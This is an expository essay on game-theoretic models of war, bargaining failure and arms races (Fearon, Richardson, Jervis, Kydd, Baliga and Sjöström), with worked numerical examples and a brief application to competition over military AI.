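# Game theory of arms races, institutions that might prevent war, and military AI

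## Why costly wars are a puzzle for game theory

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Economists and political scientists have applied it to war and armament since at least 1960, when the economist Thomas Schelling described most conflicts as bargaining problems. They ask why states pay for weapons, why a few disputes end in fighting while most do not, and whether talks, mediators, inspectors or treaties can keep the peace. The prevailing answer treats war as a breakdown of bargaining. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes how this view displaced an older one in which states simply sought victory. Writers on artificial intelligence have since borrowed the model. Delaney uses it in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, and Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies it to conflict between AI systems and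 humans.

### Players, strategies and equilibrium

A game consists of a set of players, each player's possible strategies, and the payoff each player receives under every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan of action.

Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a territory or influence over a neighbour. If they fight, the war destroys part of the prize, and the winner takes the fraction v that survives. If v is 0.8 and A wins with probability 0.6, war is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A on average, and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) models war in this way, as a lottery that destroys a fixed share of the stakes.

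Now suppose the two states announce their claims at the same moment. A can claim either 0.6 of the prize or all of it, and B can claim either 0.4 or all of it. If the claims add up to more than the whole prize, there is war. Otherwise, each state gets what it claimed.

| | B claims 0.4 | B claims everything |
|---|---|---|
| **A claims 0.6** | Peace: A 0.60, B 0.40 | War: A 0.48, B 0.32 |
| **A claims everything** | War: A 0.48, B 0.32 | War: A 0.48, B 0.32 |

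A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The two moderate claims form one, because A's payoff would fall from 0.60 to 0.48 if A alone raised its claim, and B's would fall from 0.40 to 0.32 if B alone did. But the two extreme claims also form an equilibrium. When B claims everything, A gains nothing by moderating, because claims of 0.6 and 1 are still incompatible and war follows anyway. An equilibrium can therefore be bad for every player. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) notes that the full game, where a state may claim any share, has many Nash equilibria, including war in which both sides claim everything.

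### The bargaining range

The modern literature starts from a puzzle set out by the political scientist James Fearon: wars recur even though they are costly and leaders know this before they start. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) showed that these costs create room for a deal. Suppose states A and B are dividing a good worth 1, and that, after costs, A expects 0.48 from fighting and B expects 0.32. A will refuse any share below 0.48, and B will concede at most 0.68. Any share for A between 0.48 and 0.68 is better than war for both states, and these divisions make up the bargaining range.

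The range is 0.2 wide, which is exactly the amount the war would destroy. In general, if A wins with probability p, the range runs from pv to 1 − (1 − p)v. Its width is 1 − v, the two sides' combined loss from fighting, and doesn't depend on p. A change in the balance of power therefore moves the range without narrowing it. If A's chance of winning were 0.9, the range would run from 0.72 to 0.92. B would have to accept a poor settlement, but still a better one than it could expect from fighting.

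Several familiar explanations of war overlook the deals that both sides would prefer to fighting. Suppose A holds only 0.3 of the prize today. War is worth 0.48 to A, so A expects to gain by fighting, and many accounts would stop there. But B would rather raise A's share to 0.5 and keep the other 0.5 than fight for an expected 0.32, and A prefers 0.5 to 0.48. Fearon makes the same objection to explanations based on anarchy, meaning the absence of any authority above states. Anarchy explains why nobody stops an attack, but it does not by itself explain why attacking is better than a deal. An adequate explanation has to identify what keeps the two sides from agreeing on a division they both prefer to war.

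The range also does not determine how the two states divide the 0.2 that peace saves. If B can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will offer A 0.48 and keep 0.52. If A makes the offer instead, it will keep 0.68. Both states want to avoid war, but each wants the larger part of the saving, so each has a reason to bargain hard and, at times, to deceive.

### Four ways for bargaining to fail

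Private information is something one side knows about its strength or resolve that the other cannot observe. Jackson and Morelli (2009), in *The Reasons for Wars*, give an example in which A is either strong, and wins with probability 3/4, or weak, and wins with probability 1/4. B thinks the two are equally likely. If the winner of a war gets v = 0.8, a strong A will accept no less than 0.6, while a weak A will accept 0.2. If B offers 0.6, A always accepts and B keeps 0.4. If B offers 0.2, a weak A accepts and B keeps 0.8, but a strong A fights and B expects only 0.2 from the war. The low offer gives B an average of 0.5, which is better than 0.4, so B makes that offer and war breaks out whenever A is strong, which is half the time.

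A strong A would like to say that it is strong, but a weak A would say the same, so B has no reason to believe the claim. Fearon proves that, in his model, a costless announcement by one side changes neither the other side's later demand nor the risk of war (the proof covers equilibria in which the demanding state does not randomise). Costly signals work better. A bluffing state may be unwilling to mobilise its troops or sign an alliance, so a state that does these things becomes more credible, though it may also make war more likely.

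Showing one's strength can also give away a military plan. According to Fearon, before the war of 1904 Russian leaders thought they were almost certain to beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if his forces attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply said so, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan. Estimates this far apart can eliminate the range of divisions that both sides would accept. When v is 0.8, no such division exists if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1.25. In 1904 they added up to about 1.5.

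A commitment problem arises when both sides would accept a deal but one of them would later gain by breaking it. This can happen even when both sides are fully informed. Suppose that A and B settle on 0.55 for A, and that the land A receives raises its chance of winning a later war from 0.6 to 0.8. War is now worth 0.64 to A, so A would no longer accept 0.55. The shares for A that both sides would prefer to war now run from 0.64 to 0.84, so B could end up with as little as 0.16. B can foresee this, and may prefer to fight at once for 0.32. Fearon explains the Winter War of 1939 partly in this way: Finland refused to cede a few small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. The same inability to commit underlies preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later, and pre-emptive war, which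 it starts because striking first is better than being struck first.

Jackson and Morelli think commitment problems are probably the most pervasive cause of failed bargaining, and the length of wars gives some support to that. Fighting reveals strength, so if ignorance were the only obstacle, the two sides should learn what they need to know and settle. Powell cites a later count by Fearon, in which 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. After a few years of combat, the two sides generally know each other's abilities well, so private information may explain why they began fighting but is a poor explanation for why they are still fighting.

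War might also occur because the prize, such as a throne or a holy site, cannot be divided. Fearon accepts the logic but doubts that it matters much in practice, since states can compensate each other with money or with concessions on other issues. Powell argues that even without such compensation, there is a peaceful arrangement that both states prefer to war. If they draw lots for the prize and A has a 0.6 chance of winning, the lottery is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, while a war with the same odds is worth 0.48 and 0.32. The loser may refuse to honour the draw, however, so Powell sees indivisibility as a commitment problem. *Why wars keep happening*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, criticises supporters of the bargaining model for playing down how often the stakes are hard to compromise on. Powell's argument does assume that the parties would find a lottery acceptable, and people who consider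 a place sacred may well not.

The fourth possibility is coordination failure, as in the war in the table above, where each side makes an extreme claim because it expects the other to do so. Theorists disagree about how seriously to take this. Fearon discusses a related case, in which neither state wants to attack unless it expects an attack, and finds it far-fetched that two states able to talk to each other would end up fighting for this reason. Powell calls coordination problems a weak solution to the puzzle at best, unless theory can explain why players would settle on an equilibrium that is worse for both.

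Talking beforehand does little to prevent war if states bargain by moving first. Baliga and Sjöström describe a game in which each state tries to bind itself to a demand, for instance by occupying ground that it could not leave without losing face. Each attempt succeeds with probability q. If both states try, they are locked into incompatible positions with probability q², so if q is one half, a war that neither side chose breaks out one time in four. Their historical example is the Ohio valley in the 1750s, where France and Britain built forts and sent expeditions to stake claims. Local commanders clashed, and neither government found a way to back down.

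### Arming, and what institutions can do about it

Arming raises the same puzzle. Suppose A and B each spend 0.05 on weapons and their efforts cancel out, so that A's chance of winning stays at 0.6. The same settlement without the weapons would leave each state 0.05 better off. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that arming is harder to explain than war, because war is rare and arming is everywhere. They put the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2 per cent of its output. Even when one side gains an advantage from its weapons, the two could in principle have negotiated the division that the new balance of power would produce and saved the money. Each state may arm because it fears the other will do so in secret, but a state could dispel that fear by letting inspectors in, so one also has to explain why states so often refuse.

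An institution, in a broad sense, is any standing arrangement through which states handle disputes, such as direct talks, an inspection regime, a hotline, a treaty or a mediator (a neutral third party who hears each side in confidence and proposes terms). None of these can compel a sovereign state the way a court with a police force can compel a citizen. Jackson and Morelli argue that even the United Nations can enforce an agreement only if its members want to, so their incentives become part of the problem. An agreement between states has to be self-enforcing, which means that each side keeps it because it gains by doing so. Reputation can help, because a state with many treaties may honour one it would like to break if breaking it could endanger the others.

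Institutions can therefore help prevent war, but how much they must do depends on why bargaining would fail without them. In the table above, a treaty that names the division 0.6 and 0.4 is enough. Once each state expects the other to claim its treaty share, neither gains by claiming more, so the treaty needs no enforcement. Naming a division helps much less when B cannot tell a strong A from a weak one, because B does not know which division to accept. In that case, an institution would have to change what the states can credibly learn about each other. If the states face a commitment problem, it would have to slow the shift in power or make states lose more by breaking a promise.

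### States as single rational actors

This reasoning treats a state as one person who calculates correctly, but governments are coalitions, leaders have careers to protect, and people misjudge their chances. However, "rational" is a weaker requirement in these models than in ordinary speech. Jackson and Morelli require only that an actor choose the best available action given its own goals and beliefs. The beliefs may be false, and the goals may be the leader's own rather than the state's.

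In the running example, the costs of war reduce its value to A by 0.12, from 0.6 to 0.48. A leader of A who escapes all of those costs values war at 0.6, so the range of settlements acceptable to both sides shrinks to between 0.6 and 0.68. If victory would also bring that leader glory or security in office worth 0.4, he values war at more than 0.68, the most that B will concede, and no settlement can satisfy both. Jackson and Morelli count such conflicts of interest between leaders and citizens as a separate cause of war, which can apply even when agreements are perfectly enforceable. They add that citizens may knowingly choose a hawkish leader to get better terms in negotiations, accepting some risk of war in exchange. In a divided state, factions may outvote one another in turn, so that the government has no stable preferences for anyone to bargain with.

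Bias is harder to fit into Fearon's approach, and he supplies some of the evidence against that approach himself. If private information about military strength were often the cause of war, rational leaders should lower their estimate of their own chances whenever an opponent stands firm, since firmness suggests strength. Fearon knew of no clear case of leaders reasoning this way in a crisis, although they often revised their view of the other side's willingness to fight. He concludes that limited reasoning may well explain more disagreements about relative power than private information does. Sharing accurate information may therefore not bring two governments to the same estimate of their relative power.

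The models are still useful as a baseline. They show that war can break out between states that make no mistakes and whose leaders serve their citizens faithfully, so better leaders would not prevent every war. They are poor at predicting particular wars, because secrets and anarchy are always present, as Fearon admits, yet peace is the usual condition. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a given crisis ended in fighting is close to explaining why a coin came up heads. The models are better at comparing situations. The two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning should add up to 1. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, they can add up to as much as 1.25 before no deal is acceptable to both sides. If war destroys only a twentieth, the limit is just over 1.05.

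## Games that describe arms races

### What counts as an arms race

Two hostile states can both buy weapons without being in an arms race. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, describes arms races as lasting rivalries between pairs of hostile powers that acquire military capability to compete with each other. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed a stricter test, which Scharre (2021) applies to artificial intelligence in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. Wallace's test requires the military spending of two or more states to grow abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry. He put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 20 or 25. A budget growing by 5 per cent a year doubles in about 14 years, compared with less than four years at 20 per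 cent.

A state that replaces its old tanks with better ones is therefore modernising, even if it has a particular rival in mind. In a technology race, states compete to adopt something like electricity or the internal combustion engine across their whole economies, and any military advantage comes later and indirectly. Scharre gives the example of industrialisation. Between 1830 and 1890, Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per head, while Russia's grew by 7 per cent.

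### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, began in those years to write the causes of war as a system of equations. If x is the level of A's arms and y the level of B's, his model of an arms race is

dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

The term dx/dt is the rate at which A's arms grow. The constant a measures how strongly A arms in response to B's arms. The constant m, which Richardson called fatigue, measures how strongly the cost of A's existing arms holds it back. The constant g stands for A's grievances, which would lead it to arm even if B had no weapons. The constants b, n and h are the equivalents for B.

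Suppose a and b are 0.5 and the other four constants are 1. If both states start with no arms, each begins to arm at a rate of 1. When both have reached 1, the rate has fallen to 0.5 − 1 + 1 = 0.5, and when both have reached 2, it is zero. If they overshoot to 3, their arms shrink, so both sides settle at 2. If a and b are 1.5 instead, each state's arms grow at a rate of 2 when both are at 2, and at a rate of 3 when both are at 4, so the race accelerates without limit. In general, the two sides settle only if restraint outweighs reaction, meaning that mn is greater than ab.

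Grievances affect where the race goes but not whether it is stable. Doubling g and h in the stable example makes both sides settle at 4 instead of 2. Richardson also let these constants be negative, for states that are content with each other. If a and b are 1.5 and g and h are −1, there is a tipping point at 2. If both states start above it, they race without limit, and if both start below it, they disarm completely.

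Adding a third state can destabilize an arms race that would be stable between any two. Suppose each state reacts to each rival with a strength of 0.6 and restrains itself with a strength of 1. Any two of them alone would reach stable levels of arms, because the product of their restraints (1 × 1 = 1) is greater than the product of their reactions (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36). With three, each state reacts to its two rivals with a combined strength of 1.2, which exceeds its restraint of 1, so arms levels grow without limit.

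Richardson took the exponential growth in military spending by the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914 as support for his model. But as Smith points out, spending can also grow exponentially because of pressures inside each country, such as a powerful arms industry, or because both countries are responding to a third. Attempts to estimate the equations from spending data have found little evidence that rivals react to each other in a stable way. India and Pakistan between 1962 and 1997 looked like an exception, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both tested nuclear weapons. It is also hard to say what would refute the model, because the constant m could measure exhaustion, bureaucratic inertia or the speed at which a state moves towards a target, and each interpretation implies different values.

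The states in Richardson's equations make no choices, including whether to go to war. Richardson wrote that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He suggested that a runaway race could end in war, though Smith notes that it could also end in bankruptcy. Whether arms races do lead to war is a separate question.

### Three games of arming

Game theory, by contrast, models states as reasoning about their choices. In the simplest version, A and B each decide once whether to arm or show restraint, without seeing the other's decision. The table gives one state's payoffs in three such games, and the other state's payoffs follow the same pattern. The numbers are points for comparing outcomes rather than shares of the prize.

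| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It arms alone | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Both arm | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by arming whatever the other state does. If the other does not arm, arming gives it a payoff of 5 rather than 4, and if the other arms, 2 rather than 0. Both therefore arm and get 2, although each would get 4 if neither armed. Promising not to arm does not change this, since each state would gain by breaking its promise even if it were sure that the other would keep its own.

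The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare alone. The payoffs are the same as before, except that arming alone now yields 3 instead of 5, so a state that is sure the other will restrain itself prefers to do the same. Mutual restraint and mutual arming are both equilibria. Let p be the probability that the other state restrains itself. Restraint then yields 4p on average, and arming yields 3p + 2(1 − p), so restraint is better only if p is above 2/3. A state that is only 60 per cent sure the other will restrain itself will therefore arm, even though both prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome.

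In chicken, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, mutual arming is the worst outcome for both states. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, says that a rivalry turns into chicken when a breakdown in cooperation would be harmful enough. A state should give way if it expects the other to arm, since it then gets 2 instead of 0, but it should arm if it expects the other to give way. Each therefore tries to convince the other that it will not back down, by binding itself in advance or by seeming not to understand the danger. If neither succeeds and each is unsure what the other will do, then in equilibrium each arms with probability 1/3, so both arm one time in nine.

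Jervis uses these payoffs to ask what would make cooperation more likely. In the stag hunt above, changing any one of the four payoffs by one point in the right direction lowers the confidence a state needs in the other's restraint from 2/3 to 1/2. For instance, if the payoff for restraining alone were 1 instead of 0, a state would restrain whenever it thought the other more likely than not to do the same. Jervis regards the fear of being exploited as the strongest of these influences. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could watch events on the Continent and act late because the sea protected it, while Austria had strong neighbours and could not wait for an aggressor to show itself. Similarly, in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a time, while supporters believed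 that a Soviet lead would be a catastrophe.

Making mutual arming worse for both states also encourages restraint in a stag hunt, but only up to a point. If mutual arming becomes worse than being the only one to show restraint, each state knows that the other would rather give way than arm too, and may try to exploit that.

### Repeated play and the time it takes to notice cheating

Rivals usually face the choice to arm year after year, which can rescue restraint even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each state restrains until it sees the other arm, and then arms for ever. Let the discount factor d be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with this one. It is low if leaders are impatient or expect the rivalry to end soon. A state that cheats gains 1 point in the round when it cheats, because it gets 5 instead of 4, and loses 2 points in every later round, because it gets 2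 instead of 4. The cheating doesn't pay if

1 ≤ 2d/(1 − d),

which means that d must be at least 1/3.

This assumes that the victim notices at once and responds in the next round. If it takes two rounds to notice, the cheat collects the extra point twice before the punishment starts, and restraint holds only if d² is at least 1/3, or d at least 0.58. With a delay of three rounds, d must be at least 0.69. States that could keep an agreement if they detected cheating at once may therefore be unable to keep it if they detect cheating late, which is a large part of the case for inspection. Jervis also recommends breaking one large exchange of concessions into many small ones, so that each side risks little at any step and can see whether the other has kept its word before taking the next.

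Even patient states may arm, however, because permanent arming remains an equilibrium of the repeated game. Suppose that d = 0.5 and each state picks one of two plans for the whole rivalry, either to restrain until cheated or to always arm. If both plan to restrain, each gets a total of 8. If both always arm, each gets 4. If one always arms and the other restrains until cheated, the first gets 7 and the second gets 2. These payoffs have the same order as in the stag hunt. A state no longer gains by arming against a restrained opponent, but it will again choose restraint only if it thinks the other will do so with a probability above 2/3.

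Mistakes make cooperation harder. In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. A state may be unsure about what its rival wants, what its rival has done, or what its rival thinks the state itself has done. States can return to cooperation after a false alarm if both know it occurred. But if only one saw the alarm, the other regards its response as unprovoked aggression, and a single error may start a long or even permanent conflict. The paper's example is Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the US House of Representatives, which most Americans thought consistent with existing policy but China considered a serious escalation.

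### The security dilemma and trust

In a stag hunt, two states may arm even though both would be content with things as they are. Jervis argues that this happens so easily between states partly because many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. A householder who puts bars on the windows, by contrast, threatens nobody. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary Edward Grey told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right, because a navy strong enough to protect British shipping could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever the British intended.

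The dilemma is worse when leaders don't know they are in it. A government sure of its own peaceful intentions may assume its rival is sure of them too, and then conclude that a rival who objects must be planning an attack. Jervis quotes the US Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, where Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that no country had reason to fear the treaty unless it was contemplating aggression. But leaders who know about the security dilemma can make the opposite mistake. British governments in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because they believed the First World War had grown out of needless fear.

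Peaceful and aggressive states both want their rivals to believe they are peaceful. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, works out when costly signals can distinguish them. His central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Suppose a state could win its rival's trust by scrapping its long-range bombers. A peaceful state, with stag-hunt payoffs, gains 2 points from being trusted, because both sides move from arming to restraint. An aggressive state, with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs, gains 3, because it will then arm alone. Since the aggressor gains more from being trusted, a state's claim to be peaceful is weak evidence that it is. But if a peaceful state loses 1 point by giving up the bombers, and an aggressor loses 4 because it needs them for an attack, only the peaceful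 state will scrap them.

*Signaling under the Security Dilemma* reports laboratory experiments on Kydd's model that strongly support the direction of the effects he predicted. Such experiments can test whether people reason roughly as the model assumes, but not whether governments have signals that are harder for an aggressive government to send than for a peaceful one. Such signals may be hard to find because many weapons are as useful for defence as for attack.

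### How a small fear can spread

In the stag hunt with fixed payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it is at least 2/3 confident that its rival will too, so a 5 per cent chance that the rival always arms is no reason to arm. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that, without signals, states can arm even when nearly all of them are peaceful, if each is also unsure how strongly the other is inclined to arm.

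In their model, each of two leaders decides whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds, that leader gains μ and the other loses D by falling behind. A leader who builds also bears a cost c, which can include political or moral costs. Each leader knows their own c but not the other's, and the two costs are independent. A leader whose c is below μ will build no matter what the other does.

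Suppose D is 10, μ is 0.4, and c is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 8. Only 5 per cent of leaders have a cost below 0.4, and they build whatever their rival does. A leader with a cost of 0.6 would rather not build against a peaceful rival, but has a 5 per cent chance of facing someone who always builds. Building avoids a loss of 10 in that case, which adds 0.5 to its expected benefit. In the other 95 per cent of cases, building brings a gain of 0.4, which adds another 0.38. The total of 0.88 is more than the leader's cost of 0.6, so this leader builds. So does everyone else with a cost below 0.88, which makes 11 per cent of all leaders.

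Each leader can work this out about the other, so the risk that the other will build rises from 5 to 11 per cent. Building is then worthwhile for any leader whose cost is below about 1.46, which is 18 per cent of leaders. Repeating the reasoning raises the share to 27, 37, 50, 65 and 82 per cent, and then to everyone. In the only equilibrium, both leaders build, although each is 95 per cent sure that the other would prefer that neither did. The whole spiral takes place in the leaders' reasoning, before either has built any weapons.

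The spread of fear depends on how the costs are distributed. Baliga and Sjöström prove that everyone builds, however small μ is, under what they call the multiplier condition, which requires that for every cost c, D times the probability that the rival's cost is below c is at least c. If the other 95 per cent of leaders all had costs above 4, none of them would build against a 5 per cent risk, and the fear would not spread. It also cannot spread if everyone knows one leader's cost. The result therefore applies to leaders who are very uncertain of each other, and does not show that one fanatic in twenty is always enough to start an arms race.

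Baliga and Sjöström then let both leaders speak before they decide. This is cheap talk, meaning that it is free and not binding. The economist Robert Aumann objected, about stag hunts in general, that each player wants the other to show restraint whatever it plans to do itself, so everyone will claim to be peaceful. Talk would indeed achieve nothing if only tough leaders identified themselves as tough. But the game has an equilibrium in which leaders with an intermediate cost of arming speak like hawks, while those with the highest and lowest costs speak like doves.

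| | B speaks as a dove | B speaks as a hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **A speaks as a dove** | Each builds only if very tough | Both build |
| **A speaks as a hawk** | Both build | Neither builds |

The leaders with the lowest costs of arming, whom Baliga and Sjöström call very tough, pose as doves because they want an unarmed rival, and most unarmed rivals are doves. Normal leaders, whose costs are high, speak as doves because speaking as hawks would draw them into more arms races. Fairly tough leaders, whose costs are in between, care most about matching the other side's actions. They give up some chances of peace by speaking as hawks, but they always know what will happen next.

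After two dovish messages, each leader knows that the other is not fairly tough. Fear would have spread from the very tough to the normal through the fairly tough, so once these are ruled out, a normal leader can accept the small risk of being deceived. As μ approaches zero, so does the share of leaders who always build, and the probability that both sides show restraint approaches one, though sometimes slowly. In the example where 5 per cent of leaders always build, solving Baliga and Sjöström's equations gives mutual restraint in about 44 per cent of cases, compared with none if the leaders cannot talk. If μ is cut to a tenth of its value, so that only one leader in 200 always builds, the figure is about 73 per cent.

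In the bargaining model described earlier, Fearon found that merely claiming to be strong changed nothing. Talk can work in this game because most leaders want to match the other side's choice, whereas in Fearon's model each wants a larger share of the prize. Talk would also fail in a prisoner's dilemma. In any equilibrium where talk prevents some arms races, leaders who always build will sometimes deceive a rival into trusting them and then arm.

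Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of each style of negotiation. In 1912 Britain sincerely tried to stop its naval race with Germany. Winston Churchill proposed a one-year pause in shipbuilding, and Germany refused. In 1935 Hitler signed an accord that limited his fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's, with no intention of keeping to it. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire and later concluded successful arms control agreements with it. These cases fit the categories, but Baliga and Sjöström chose them as illustrations, and a handful of negotiations could fit many other theories.

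### Which game fits real rivalries

Two states that are both arming look the same from outside whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or have failed to trust each other in a stag hunt. Only in a prisoner's dilemma would each still arm if it were certain the other would not, and governments seldom have to reveal whether they would. Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memorandum, Britain would gain if it built alone and would be much worse off if only Russia built, and if both built, the two lines would cancel out and the money would be wasted. The memorandum recommends building. It never mentions the possibility that neither side builds, so it doesn't show whether Britain would have preferred that to building alone, which is the comparison that distinguishes a stag hunt from a prisoner's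 dilemma.

Historians and theorists disagree about the larger cases for the same reason. Many accounts of the years before 1914 describe a stag hunt, in which each side took the other's arms as proof of hostility. Kydd (2007), in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, rejects the common view that both sides in the Cold War were willing to compromise but failed to because of mistrust. He argues that most of the mistrust was justified, because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy. His earlier model also implied that only a small share of conflicts arise between two states that both just want security. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that such conflicts can be common when a rivalry goes on over time, even if misperceptions are very rare. Some scholars reject every model in which states respond to each other. Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith cites, thought the demands of national armaments policy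 drove arms programmes from within. If he is right about a given state, its rival's restraint will not slow its arms programme.

Scharre argued in 2021 that there was no arms race in military AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon and military spending on it was too small. An estimate for fiscal year 2020 put the US Defense Department's AI research and development at $5 billion, or about 0.7 per cent of its budget. Wallace's test for an arms race is growth in total military spending, so even a fast-growing AI programme can be too small to meet it. To lift the growth of a $700 billion budget from 5 to 10 per cent by itself, AI spending would have had to rise by $35 billion in a single year, to eight times its level. By that test Scharre's conclusion was sound for 2020, but states could compete intensely over one technology for years before their total spending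 grew fast enough to meet the test.

Scharre prefers to call the competition a security dilemma. If one state automates more of its forces to react faster, its rivals become less secure and may automate too, until people can no longer keep up with the fighting. He compares this to the evolutionary arms race between predators and prey, in which both get faster and neither gains an advantage. He also worries that talk of a race will lead militaries to cut corners on testing.

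Scharre's account suggests a stag hunt more than a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks militaries want reliable weapons and control over their own forces, and would give up some of that control mainly for fear that a rival would do so first. If so, reassurance could help. It would help less if some governments would prefer to automate even when their rivals did not, and budgets don't reveal that preference. Cheating would also be hard to detect because, as Scharre notes, AI systems are harder to count than ships or ballistic missiles. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma above, if a state needed five rounds to notice cheating, the discount factor required for restraint would rise from 0.33 to 0.80.

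## When arming deters war and when it brings war on

*Arms Races and the Onset of War* (Arlt 2018), a review of the formal models, notes that people who believe arms races lead to war often cite the Anglo-German naval race before 1914, while people who believe arms keep the peace cite the Cold War. The games of arming described above cannot show which view is right, because they include no decision to attack. Models that include one suggest that much depends on whether a rival can see the arms. A rival that sees them can match them or avoid a confrontation, but if they are hidden or due to arrive soon, it may prefer to attack first.

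### Arms that a rival can see

Suppose the prize yields an income of 1 each year and each state holds half of it. If v is 0.8, a state that attacks can expect a yearly income afterwards of 0.8 times its chance of winning, so it gains by attacking only if that chance is above 0.625. Suppose also that each state's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' total arms. A can then deter B without matching B's arms, as long as A has at least 60 per cent as many.

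Powell (1993) studied whether a balance like this can last when states choose their own arms. In his model, two states take turns dividing their resources between arms and consumption and deciding whether to attack. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, explain why, under certain conditions, the two remain armed and at peace indefinitely. Each state knows that the other will be able to respond to its arms before it can adjust them again, so each arms heavily enough to be safe against that response.

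States have to pay for this kind of peace every year, which makes it less attractive compared with war. This point is central to Fearon's (2018) *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*. If each state in the example spends 0.05 a year on arms, peace is worth only 0.45 a year to each. Suppose that a war would end the rivalry, and with it the need for arms. A state then gains by attacking if its chance of winning is above 0.5625, compared with 0.625 without the arms spending. The other state therefore needs more arms to deter an attack, which lowers the value of peace to that state as well. If each spends more than 0.1 a year, even two equally armed states would rather fight than go on paying.

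In Fearon's model, states can cooperate by limiting their arms, but only down to a level he calls the war constraint. Suppose either state could add 0.01 to its arms and attack before the other responded. The table shows the yearly value of such a surprise attack, compared with peace, when both states start with the same level of arms. It leaves out the small one-off cost of the extra weapons.

| Arms held by each state | Attacker's chance of winning | Yearly value of attacking | Yearly value of peace |
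|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 0.075 | 0.53 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

Peace holds if each state has an arms level between 0.02 and 0.075. Below that range, adding 0.01 by surprise gives an attacker too large an advantage. Above it, the arms cost too much for peace to be worth keeping. The two states do best by holding 0.02 each, and an agreement to disarm further would invite an attack. If either could add 0.02 by surprise instead of 0.01, no equal level of arms would keep the peace.

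These numbers simplify Fearon's model, in which arms also help a state get its way on disputed issues. States therefore want more arms than they need for deterrence, and can gain by agreeing to hold fewer. Unlike in the security dilemma, the waste in Fearon's model would remain even if both states were sure of each other's intentions, because each would still need enough arms to make an attack unprofitable.

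The outcome also depends on whether weapons favour the attacker. In the example, if each state holds arms of 0.05, this prevents war only if an attacker with no numerical advantage wins less than 56.25 per cent of the time. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, studies this effect first in models with fixed arms and then in models where states choose their arms. He finds that a shift from an extreme defensive advantage to an extreme offensive one moves the game out of its peaceful equilibrium.

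In an earlier draft on arms races, Fearon modeled weapons that accumulate from year to year. The states in his model can build up to a stable level without fighting, but war becomes possible if one of them departs from the expected path, and the danger is greater the earlier this happens. This suggests that an arms race can be risky even if the balance it leads to would be safe.

### Doves, hawks and deterrents

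Jackson and Morelli (2009) change the timing of Powell's model. Both states choose their arms at the same time, see each other's choices, and then decide whether to attack. If neither attacks, they choose again in the next period. A war ends the game, and the winner takes part of the loser's future output.

In one of their examples, each state produces 1 per period and cares half as much about the next period as about the present one. The winner of a war gains half of the loser's output, and the loser keeps nothing. If war also costs each side more than 0.5, the two can live in peace without arms. If it costs less than 0.125, there is an equilibrium in which each spends 0.375 on arms and they fight at once, because fighting costs less than continuing to arm. Between those costs, the probability of war in each period is strictly between zero and one, so peace may last a long time but is never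 certain to continue.

Peace generally cannot be certain, because each state would try to save money by cutting its arms. If both held equal arms and neither wanted to fight, either could cut its arms slightly without provoking an attack. But if arms fell far enough, a state could gain by arming heavily and attacking. Jackson and Morelli find an exception only where states are exactly indifferent between peace and war, and a slight change in the cost of war would eliminate it.

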